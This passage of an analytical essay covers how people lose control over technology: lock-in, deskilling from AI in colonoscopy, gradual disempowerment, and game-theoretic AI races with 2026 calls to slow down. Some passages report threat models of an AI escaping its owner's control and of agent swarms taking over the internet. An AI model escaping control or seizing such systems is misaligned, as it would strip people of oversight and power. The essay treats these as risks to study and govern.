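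Faster AI components also leave people less time to intervene. Chin and colleagues cite the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's "control paradox", in which people may have to give up control at a lower level to keep it at a higher one. The automatic pause in Chicago worked this way, since nobody at the exchange had to decide at 2:45:28 whether to stop trading. Chin and colleagues also warn that attempts to secure control can become new disturbances, as Knight's engineers found.

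AI might also have prevented some of these accidents. A program that compared all the readings at Three Mile Island could probably have identified the leak long before the operators did. The operators would still have had to decide whether to believe the program, and the pilots of Flight 447 did not act on a correct alarm. Operators would face the same decision with an AI that usually gives good advice but cannot show its reasons.

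Barrett and colleagues focus on a simple arrangement with one controller, and say they have not yet fully dealt with groups of AI agents or systems where nobody is in overall control. The flash crash happened in such a system, though with programs much simpler than AI agents. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders traded in the same pattern during the crash as on the three days before it, so testing their programs one at a time would probably have revealed nothing wrong.

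## Technologies that people can no longer change or do without

Knight Capital could have ended its losses at any moment by disconnecting its servers. A technology can rarely be switched off with so little disruption. A city that discovers a flaw in its sewers has to keep using them while it decides what to do, and it may well decide to leave the flaw unfixed.

Economists call it lock-in when people keep a technology because switching would be too difficult or expensive, even if another would serve them better. Dependence goes further, because people cannot do without what the technology provides, regardless of its design or supplier. Both can leave people unable to change course even when every machine works as intended.

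### Early ignorance and late expense

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, they have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive. The control loop therefore fails at sensing early on and at intervention later.

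Established technologies are hard to change partly for political reasons. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes groups that form around a technology, have an interest in keeping it, and obstruct attempts to control it.

Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies that they could correct cheaply once they discovered a mistake. He didn't think better forecasting would solve the problem. His advice is sensible, but some technologies require a commitment that is hard to reverse. A country can't build a railway, for example, without choosing a track width.

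### How a small lead becomes permanent

The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in 1989 how people can get locked into a technology without anyone making a mistake. In his model, people choose between two technologies, A and B, one at a time and in random order. Half prefer A and half prefer B. Suppose each person gains 10 from the technology they prefer or 8 from the other, plus 0.1 for every earlier user of the one they choose, because a popular technology has more repair shops, spare parts and people who know how to use it.

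At first everyone picks their favourite. But someone who prefers A will choose B as soon as

8 + 0.1 × (users of B) > 10 + 0.1 × (users of A)

which is true once B leads by more than 20 users. If A has 50 users and B has 71, for example, a person who prefers A would get 15 from A and 15.1 from B. That person picks B, which increases B's lead, so the next one has even more reason to do the same. From then on nobody chooses A.

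Until that point, each arrival moves the lead up or down by one, like a running tally of coin tosses. On average, it takes 441 tosses (21 × 21) for either heads or tails to get 21 ahead. In this example A and B are equally good and equally likely to win, so nobody could predict the winner from their merits.

The harm comes later, if the losing technology improves. Suppose 1,000 people use A when engineers improve B, making it worth 50 more to everyone. Someone who prefers B now gets 108 from A and would get only 60 by switching alone. Each person would get at least 158 if all 1,000 switched together, but they are stuck with A because nobody gains by switching first.

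Railway gauges, the distances between the rails, are a real example. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, notes that the United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before the Civil War, and that the Union's victory did much to decide which of them became the standard. But railways could still change an established gauge by acting together. Those in the American South had kept a wider gauge, and in 1886 they agreed to switch at the same time. Over about two days, their workers moved one rail inwards on more than 11,000 miles of track.

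### The dispute over the typewriter keyboard

The QWERTY keyboard is the best-known and most disputed example of lock-in. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David argued that typewriter makers had settled on the layout in the 1870s partly to stop the type bars from jamming. Typists then learned QWERTY because offices used it, which gave offices a reason to keep buying QWERTY machines. In the 1930s August Dvorak patented a layout that was supposed to be much faster. David cited US Navy experiments in which typists retrained on Dvorak's layout made up the cost of their retraining within ten days of full-time work, but hardly anyone switched.

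Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 with *The Fable of the Keys*. They found the Navy's comparison badly designed and pointed out that Dvorak had been the Navy's leading expert on such studies during the war. In a more careful test for the US government in 1956, ten typists needed well over 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on the Dvorak layout. Typists who spent the time practising on QWERTY improved more. If the layout's advantage was only a few percent, as later studies suggested, offices were right not to retrain anyone.

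Liebowitz and Margolis seem to have the stronger argument about the keyboard. Anyone can now change the layout on a computer in a few seconds, and very few people do. This doesn't refute Arthur's model, because people can be locked in to something nearly as good as the alternative. But it means that the survival of an old technology is not by itself evidence of harm. We also need to know how much better the alternative would be.

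### Removing CFCs and leaded petrol

People have almost completely got rid of two entrenched technologies that were clearly harmful, leaded petrol and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). The American engineer Thomas Midgley helped to invent both. In 1921 he found that tetraethyl lead stopped petrol engines from knocking, and in 1928 he helped to develop CFCs to replace refrigerator gases that could poison people or catch fire.

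CFCs fit Collingridge's description closely. They do not burn and are barely toxic, and nobody had much reason to suspect them until 1974. That year the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. By then people worldwide were using CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and spray cans. The United States banned them from most spray cans in 1978, which was relatively easy because a pump or another gas could replace them. Replacing them in refrigerators took longer. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol. With a few exemptions, rich countries stopped making CFCs by 1996 and developing countries by 2010.

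A 1997 study for the Canadian government estimated that the protocol would cost the world about $235 billion by 2060 and bring almost twice that in benefits to fishing, farming and materials, not counting any lives saved. The delay also did lasting damage, because CFCs stay in the air for decades. Scientists do not expect the ozone over Antarctica to recover until about 2066. Some of the replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments agreed to cut those as well.

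Collingridge used lead in petrol as one of his own examples of entrenchment, but it fits the first half of his dilemma less well. People already knew that lead was poisonous. Workers who made the additive died of it in 1924, and several American cities and states banned it for a time. But no one had proof that the small doses from car exhausts harmed the public, and for decades the industry paid for much of the research on that question. The industries that grow up around a technology can therefore prolong ignorance of its harms as well as resist efforts to fix them.

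Lead ruins catalytic converters, which most new American cars had from 1975, so petrol stations had to stock unleaded fuel. In 1985 the US Environmental Protection Agency ordered refiners to remove about 90 percent of the remaining lead from leaded petrol within a year. It expected this to cost about $600 million in 1986 and to bring benefits worth roughly ten times as much. The average American's blood lead has fallen by more than 90 percent since the late 1970s. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021, 98 years after the fuel was first sold.

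So even a technology that nearly everyone uses can be phased out, though it may take decades. It helped that relatively few companies made the chemicals, that those companies could develop substitutes, and that governments could regulate them. It probably helped most that people could keep what they cared about, including their cars and refrigerators. Phasing out driving or refrigeration itself would have been far harder.

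### Butler's argument from dependence

Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, worried about this kind of dependence in 1863. *Darwin among the Machines*, his letter to a Christchurch newspaper, treated machines as a new form of life that evolves much faster than animals. People breed and feed machines, he wrote, and grow more subservient to them every day. He recommended destroying every machine immediately, and argued that if readers found this impossible, that proved their servitude had already begun.

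Samuel Butler developed the argument in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), which describes a country that has destroyed nearly all its modern machinery. The scholar who persuaded the inhabitants to do so argues that if people lost every machine, every tool and all knowledge of how to make more, they would be extinct in six weeks. Machines can become masters without rebelling, because people profit from each improvement and keep making more, and so "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master."

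Butler also presents the opposing view through a second scholar in the novel, who says that machines are extra limbs, so a man with a spade has lengthened his forearm. On this view, needing machines is no more humiliating than needing legs.

As it stands, Butler's argument is too broad, because it would also make wheat the master of the people who would starve without it. Farmers still decide where to sow wheat and which varieties to keep. Dependence removes the option of doing without something but leaves many others. It becomes a loss of control when people can no longer choose among those others either, or when the supply fails and they have forgotten how to manage without it.

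In *The Machine Stops* (1909), E. M. Forster imagined a technology that people could neither repair nor live without. They live alone in underground rooms, where the Machine supplies food, air, music and conversation at the touch of a button. Each technician knows one small part of it, and in all the world "there was not one who understood the monster as a whole." When the music develops a jarring noise and the bathwater starts to smell, people complain at first, then get used to it. Eventually the apparatus that repairs the Machine needs repair itself, and nobody can do it, so the Machine stops and everyone who depends on it dies.

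### When people change their goals to fit the means

The people in Forster's story stop minding the bad music, and that may be more disturbing than the breakdown. Winner called this kind of adjustment "reverse adaptation". People change their goals to suit the means they already have, instead of choosing a goal and then looking for a means to it. Winner thought that standards such as efficiency, speed and precise measurement had spread in this way, according to part of his discussion reprinted by Mars Hill Audio. These standards make sense for running a machine, but people then apply them to parts of life where they would once have seemed out of place.

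Winner thought that large organisations did this on purpose as well as by habit. An organisation with costly equipment may look for a new mission after completing the old one, or advertise to create the demand it then supplies. He drew partly on Ellul, who argued that people treat their goals as settled and put all their effort into finding better techniques, until they lose the habit of discussing goals.

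Reverse adaptation is hard to detect because it affects how people set goals rather than whether they reach them. For example, a school that teaches only what its tests can measure may still meet all its targets.

People also change their goals for good reasons, which is a difficulty for Winner's idea. Few people wanted to hear an orchestra at home before there were recordings, and it would be odd to call that wish a loss of control. A fair test is whether people could still pursue the old goal if they wanted to, and how hard that would be. Someone who enjoys recordings can still go to a concert, but a person who would rather not drive has little choice in a suburb without pavements or buses.

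### Forgetting how to do without

People who use a machine for long enough may lose the skill to do the work themselves. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this matters most in the best automated systems. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But when almost nothing happens, nobody can watch attentively for much more than half an hour, and operators who never practise lose the skills they will need. They also have to take over when the work is hardest, because something unusual has gone wrong.

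Bainbridge concluded that an automatic system that hardly ever fails may need the greatest investment in operator training. She also warned that the first operators of such a system have skills from working manually that their successors will lack. The co-pilots of Flight 447, who had little practice in flying manually, fit her description well.

The most discussed recent evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021 to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. The clinics used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months afterwards. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000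 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. According to Fortune (2025), Romańczyk called the result a surprise and suspected that the doctors had come to rely too much on the AI.

There are good reasons for caution. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. The later patients were somewhat different, and the researchers adjusted for age and sex but could not adjust for everything. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) notes that the researchers also had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much doctors find.

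When doctors in the study used the AI, they found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, fewer than they had found unaided before it arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because the doctors who worked without it had already lost some of their skill. But the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, in which case the headline figures overstate how much skill the doctors lost.

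A Norwegian trial found no such loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The researchers counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
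| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only significant change was that the inexperienced doctors improved while they had the AI. Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it, so any loss of skill may be temporary. The AI also didn't help the experienced Norwegians, so they had little reason to rely on it. The trial has its own weaknesses, since doctors judged polyp size by eye and one of the inexperienced doctors did only 14 examinations in the last phase.

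*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes the Polish result as a signal that needs further testing, which seems about right. If doctors do lose skill, patients may not suffer as long as the AI is always available and makes up for the loss. But a clinic that cannot manage without the AI has also lost much of its ability to notice the AI's mistakes.

### Gradual disempowerment

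A clinic can retrain its doctors. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, ask what would happen if AI took over most work everywhere, so that the economy, the state and culture all stopped needing people. They argue in six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly just because nothing works without their labour and thought.
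3. If AI does the work instead, institutions need people less, and both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may be better at pursuing those too.
5. The damage spreads. A company that has replaced its workers can use the profits to lobby for rules that let it replace more.
6. In the end, people can no longer command resources or affect what happens, and may not be able to secure even their basic needs.

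In this argument, managers and officials adopt AI because it is cheaper or better, and partly because rivals who use it would otherwise overtake them. No AI system has to seek power or disobey anyone. Most of the work AI would take over, such as accounting, law and administration, doesn't require a robot's body, although replacing an army's soldiers would.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have less and less say in what the economy produces or the government does. In absolute disempowerment, they cannot afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them. The first is much like Butler's fear that people would live comfortably off machines and have no way to change the arrangement.

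The process might begin while people still appear to be doing the work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that workers will first compete with teams of people and AI. If those teams win because they are faster, but their human members let the AI make the value judgments, much of the work may drift away from what people want before anyone loses a job to a machine.

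Critics object that the argument leaves out resistance. Jedlička says such scenarios include only the feedback that makes things worse and assume that society would not react to its own decline. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly to win limits on the use of AI. Countries also differ in their laws and institutions, so a single worldwide decline seems unlikely. These are good reasons not to treat the outcome as certain. But the loom-breakers lost, and Jedlička concedes that the direct effect of such revolts was often short-lived.

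*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online essay, makes a different objection. It argues that even if nobody earns wages, people will still own the companies and machines, so the income will go to human owners, and governments could tax it and share it out. A few people would then probably hold enormous power, but humanity as a whole would not lose it. The essay estimates that the disempowerment of everyone, without serious misalignment, is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Melman, who held that people can be captives only of other people, would presumably have agreed.

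This is the strongest criticism, and it probably refutes the claim that everyone would lose power. It is less reassuring for most people, who own little. Workers who lose their savings can still earn, whereas people who live entirely on investments or state payments lose everything if the government stops protecting their property or paying them.

People can also own something on paper without controlling it. Britain collects its taxes through His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king does not decide how to spend the money. However, English kings lost much of their power in a civil war and a revolution rather than gradually, and Parliament tried and beheaded Charles I. The owners of AI companies would probably notice a threat to their own position and fight back, as Charles did.

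### If institutions no longer need people

The second step of the argument is about an ordinary safeguard that people seldom think of as one, which is that a government needs many people to cooperate with it. In March 1920 right-wing troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a civil servant, as head of a new government. Workers went on a general strike that cut off transport and power, many civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, and officials of the central bank refused to give him money. Although he had soldiers and controlled the government buildings, he could not get anything done, and he gave up within five days.

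An AI system that did those officials' jobs would have carried out Kapp's orders, unless somebody had built it to refuse. Earlier technologies left governments and employers more dependent on people who could refuse. The power loom replaced weavers, but the British government still needed thousands of soldiers to put down the men who broke the looms, and the mill owners still needed workers. People who lost one kind of work could usually move to another, so they kept some bargaining power. In the United States, labour's share of national income has stayed at around 60 percent for over a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues. If AI can do nearly all kinds of work, the people it replaces may have no other work to move to.

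Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) point out in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a country's power used to depend on its wealth and population. AI agents turn capital into labour, so power may come to depend more on how many advanced chips a country has. Governments would then have less reason to keep their citizens healthy, educated and content.

Some governments already need their citizens' work less than others do. Political scientists call countries that live largely on oil or similar income "rentier states". Kulveit and colleagues cite them as evidence that governments become less responsive to their people when they don't rely on taxing them. But the evidence is mixed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and reported in 2011 that oil wealth did not generally lead to dictatorship. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so good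 institutions may survive if they are in place before the money arrives. But even Norway needs Norwegians to staff its ministries, courts and police, so no rentier state is a full test of what AI might do.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal article, replies that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. They will probably keep the right to do these things, but their votes might not count for much if officials and soldiers could no longer refuse to serve a government that ignored the result. Culture may lose a similar safeguard. A belief that ruins its followers tends to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it whatever happened to the people who held it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts this point but argues that people with money would still strongly influence what AI produces.

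The essay also argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. Collingridge's dilemma suggests, however, that the response may come only after change has become expensive. Governments did ban CFCs after they had come into wide use, but their power to do so did not depend on CFCs. With AI, people might have to rely on strikes, taxes on wages and officials' refusal to cooperate, all of which AI would already have weakened.

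People can delegate work without losing control. By the sensible standard in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people who delegate decisions are not disempowered while they can still change the objectives, the rules and who has authority, and their disempowerment is permanent only if they have no realistic way to regain that influence. A government could check this while mistakes still do little harm, by periodically taking a decision back from an AI system and seeing whether officials can still make it.

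## Competition that no participant can stop alone

A government that regularly takes decisions back from AI, to check that its officials can still make them, will work more slowly during the exercise. A rival that skips the exercise gains an advantage, perhaps a small one in peacetime and a large one in war. Both may therefore skip it, even if they would prefer that both did it. The same problem can arise with any technology that gives its owner a competitive edge.

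### Why both sides race

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can reduce the problem to a small table. Suppose countries A and B can each develop a new weapon or hold back. If both race, both spend heavily and neither gets ahead. The numbers in the table show how much each country values each result.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
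| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2, although both would have gotten 3 if they had both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't solve it, because each country would gain by breaking its promise whether or not the other kept its own.

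Melman's advice to identify the decision-makers doesn't help here, because new leaders who valued the four results in the same way would race too.

Inspection can help. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability *p*, early enough for the other country to join the race before it falls behind. A cheat gets 2 if caught and 4 otherwise, so on average

4 × (1 − *p*) + 2 × *p* = 4 − 2*p*

When *p* is above one half, this is less than the 3 for holding back. Inspectors can therefore miss many cheats and still make cheating worse than holding back, but they have to be quick, because finding a weapon after a month is useless if it wins a war within a week.

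Fear of a shared disaster changes the game in another way. If any race, by one country or both, risks a disaster that would hurt both equally, every result except the one where both hold back falls by the expected loss, *L*, which is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. If *L* is 2, a lone racer gets 2, the country that held back gets −1, and two racers get 0 each. A should now hold back if B does, since 3 is better than 2. But if B races, A should race too, since 0 is better than −1.

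Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call this kind of game a trust dilemma, because each side wants to race only if it expects the other to. The numbers also show how much trust is enough. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *t*, then A expects

- 3*t* + (1 − *L*)(1 − *t*) from holding back
- (4 − *L*)*t* + (2 − *L*)(1 − *t*) from racing

The first is larger by *Lt* − 1, so A should hold back when *t* is greater than 1/*L*. If the expected loss *L* is 2, A should hold back only if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. If *L* is 10, a chance of just over one in ten is enough. But if A is certain that B is already racing, *t* is zero and even an enormous *L* gives A no reason to hold back, because A faces the same expected loss whether or not it races.

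That last result depends on the assumption that a second racer adds no danger. But two rivals may well cut more corners than one would alone. If A's joining would raise the expected loss by more than 1, A should hold back even while B races.

### Does technology grow by its own rules?

Ellul thought that modern societies had largely lost the ability to choose, which the players in these games still have. In *The Technological Society* (1954), he used "technique" for any methodical way of getting a result, including administration and advertising as well as machines. *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique* (Heystee, 2023) explains that older societies had few techniques, which spread slowly and had to fit into a way of life with other aims. Modern people look for the most efficient method in every field. Ellul argued that once they have calculated which method that is, they have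 nothing left to decide, just as they don't decide whether 4 is greater than 3.

New techniques also create problems that take further techniques to solve. Nuclear power stations, for example, produce waste that has to be stored. Ellul concluded that technique grows by its own rules and that morality and politics no longer direct it. According to Son, Ellul thought the only freedom people had left was to admit that they were not free and to choose not to do some of the things technology allows.

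Heystee uses this argument against people who worry that AI might one day escape control. If society already pursues efficiency instead of human ends, technology is out of control now. But efficiency depends on what people decide to count. An engineer can calculate which engine uses the least fuel, but somebody first has to decide that fuel matters more than noise. Heystee acknowledges that technique does not exist apart from the people and machines that carry it out, but this does not explain why those people don't stop.

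Rivalry is one possible reason technology as a whole can move in a direction that nobody chose. In the 1950s Heisenberg observed that the nations where science and engineering flourished had become so dominant that other nations had to take up both, whatever their own traditions. In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe developed a similar idea, which he called military–economic adaptationism. People may invent things for any number of reasons, but military and economic competition limits which inventions they can safely ignore. States and companies that adopt the ones that bring power tend to defeat the others or force them to copy.

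Japan fits this well, since its rulers did without guns only as long as the country was isolated.

Social constructivists, who study how groups of people shape technology, object that nothing about its development is automatic, and the bicycle is their standard example. The usual answer is that Ellul meant the whole system, not single devices. Dafoe gives a better answer by identifying when each side is likely to be right. The choices of particular groups matter a great deal to one device over a few years, while competition matters more across many societies over a long period.

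Even the bicycle's history includes some competition. John Dunlop introduced his air-filled tyre in 1888 to make riding less bumpy. Sporting cyclists, who didn't mind the bumps, laughed at it until riders using it started to win races.

Dafoe's version is also easier to test than Ellul's. If he is right, people should find it harder to give up a technology that would put them far ahead of their rivals than one that wouldn't.

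### Four attempts at restraint

In June 1946 the American representative Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or manage every dangerous part of the atomic industry, starting with the uranium mines. Under the plan, no country could veto punishment for violations, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and controls arranged afterwards.

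Each plan would have required one side to trust the other for years. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to stop its bomb project and admit inspectors while the Americans still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have had to disarm with no way to check whether the Soviets were building a bomb, and the Soviets were already building one. The talks had stalled by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

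Limits on nuclear tests did better. The treaty of August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that countries could detect the banned tests from a distance but not the underground ones. Inspection was the main obstacle to a complete ban, because underground explosions could resemble earthquakes and the two governments could not agree on how many times a year inspectors should visit suspicious sites.

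The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty required its signatories to give up fairly little, since they could keep developing weapons by testing underground, and both superpowers did so for decades. France and China did not sign and went on testing in the atmosphere for years. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but it did not stop the arms race.

The far more ambitious Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and possession of an entire class of weapons, but had no system of inspection. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government did not admit the violation until 1992.

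Rivalry does less to explain the American decision. President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty and with no assurance that the Soviet Union would follow. In the basic game, a country should never do this. But the United States already had nuclear weapons, its officials doubted that germs would be much use in battle, and they did not want to show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Racing alone was probably worth less than 4 to them. The two rival governments faced the same technology but valued the results differently.

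Human reproductive cloning seems to be the clearest case of successful restraint. After scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, dozens of countries banned the cloning of human babies. Some people have claimed to have cloned a baby, but nobody has produced evidence. Chinese scientists reported cloning monkeys in 2018, so biological obstacles alone may not explain the restraint.

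However, cloning hardly tests whether people can resist competition, because there was so little to gain by going first that no prisoner's dilemma arose. A country that cloned its best soldiers would have to wait about twenty years for them to grow up, and it could train other people in the meantime. The procedure also fails often, and most people find the idea repellent.

Restraint worked best where cheating brought little advantage, as with cloning, or where others could see it, as with nuclear tests in the atmosphere. According to arms control research summarised by Katzke and Futerman, inspectors have to see enough to know that a country is keeping its promise, but not so much that they learn how to defeat it. This is easier when a weapon looks different from civilian equipment, as a missile silo does. It is harder with a tank for growing bacteria, which can produce either vaccine or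 anthrax.

Four cases can't establish a rule, and the list leaves out technologies that people dropped so early that hardly anyone remembers them. But the four cases fit Dafoe's account better than Ellul's, because people did hold back when competition allowed it. Bombs, germs and cloned embryos are not robots and have no goals of their own, so people can lose control of a technology's direction through rivalry alone.

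### Does a race to superintelligence defeat itself?

Some politicians and AI developers argue that the United States must be the first to build superintelligence, an AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, because China might otherwise get there first. Katzke and Futerman accept the two assumptions behind this view, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know it. They argue that a race would then threaten the country that runs it in three ways:

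- Rivals would see the project as a threat to their survival. If they could steal its results, they would keep up. If they could not, they might attack it.
- An AI that could overwhelm any army could also overwhelm its owner if it escaped control, and a race leaves less time to prevent that.
- Whoever controlled a system like this would have as great an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, which could end the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

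They conclude that superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which America and China would both prefer to hold back together. Their own numerical example shows that this could still be difficult. They imagine an American government that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America does not. If that government considers a Chinese victory as bad as human extinction, it will race. Holding back would make sense only if an agreement reduced the chance of China building one to below 10 percent.

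In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) present a more detailed model of two countries that can race or pause. They assume that pausing is safe and that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure based loosely on surveys of researchers. If the countries fear a catastrophe enough, both pause out of self-interest. They are most likely to race when they are nearly level and the winner takes everything. Doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes pausing more attractive. Under some conditions, the leading country pauses but the one behind keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake.

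Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which in 2025 organised a public call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. This affiliation is a reason to check their assumptions, but it doesn't make the calculations wrong.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that a greater shared danger does not slow a race at all. Both countries would suffer the catastrophe whoever caused it, so the loss counts equally against racing and stopping and does not affect either country's choice. The simple game above gives the same result when *t* is zero. Tan models a race that has already begun, whereas models that find room for cooperation usually let both sides decide beforehand. The models therefore differ less in their mathematics than in whether each country can still believe that the other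 might stop.

Tan proposes making developers liable for the harm they cause and making the winner share the prize. Suppose a lone racer in the original game had to give 1.2 of its 4 to the country that held back. The racer would keep 2.8 and the other would have 2.2. Each country would then do better by holding back, no matter what the other did, even without trust or inspectors. But nobody could force a country with a decisive military advantage to share.

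### The calls to slow down in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. In it, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI development, but they did not call for an immediate slowdown. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), more than 1,200 people signed the statement, and they said that competition prevented any one laboratory from slowing down alone.

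Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, went further on 12 September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Recent incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers had helped convince him. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. This is Collingridge's dilemma again, because by the time researchers could learn more from the models, the companies had far more to lose by stopping.

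Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside every leading company with much the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that their governments then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The agreement between companies needs the government's help, partly because competition law may forbid rivals to agree on how fast they develop products.

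Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's proposal, and that OpenAI also agreed to admit evaluators. President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that whoever wins AI wins. China's leader, Xi Jinping, had warned in July that AI must not escape human control, as The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* reports, but Alberto writes that Xi dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook".

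Amodei had given China a reason for suspicion, because he also wanted democracies to keep as large a lead as possible. The New Indian Express compares his plan to the part of Roussel and colleagues' model where the leader pauses and the country behind keeps racing. In the model, the country behind stops once it fears catastrophe enough, and the newspaper complains that Amodei wrote much more about restricting China's chips than about sharing evidence of danger with Beijing. Trump's remark doesn't help either, because there is the least room for an agreement if the winner really does take everything.

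It is also unclear whether a country could check that another had slowed down. Katzke and Futerman think it could, because training a superintelligence would require enormous data centres that satellites can see. The New Indian Express replies that a data centre training a new AI looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Both may be right, in which case a limit on the number or size of data centres would be much easier to check than a limit on how fast AI improves. Evaluators inside the companies could help check the pace of improvement, but the United States and China would probably be reluctant to admit each other's evaluators.

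On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company will also test a 14-day wait before it uses a new leading model to help build a better one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. A company can therefore slow down a little by itself, but a six-week delay gives up so little that it is a weak test of the prisoner's dilemma, and Anthropic has continued smaller-scale research in the meantime.

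Amodei still considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that critics find his position too weak. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. An American law could stop the race between American companies by binding all of them at once, but it could not bind China.

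Also on 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would use the country's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to seek an agreement between governments on AI, called the "Manchester Compact". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four principles: that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers disclose risks and incidents, that independent experts can check their work, and that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the wrong hands. None limits how fast anyone may develop AI. The compact could make cheating easier to detect, but governments would still have to agree on what counts as cheating.

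At the start of December 2026 the compact was still a proposal. It would include the two countries that matter most, the United States and China, because both belong to the G20, but either could refuse to sign. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Trump had written in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Burnham hopes for signatures at a summit in November 2027, though he admits that the world cannot wait that long to act. In September Amodei had warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, which would be before the summit.

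## Machines that pursue goals of their own

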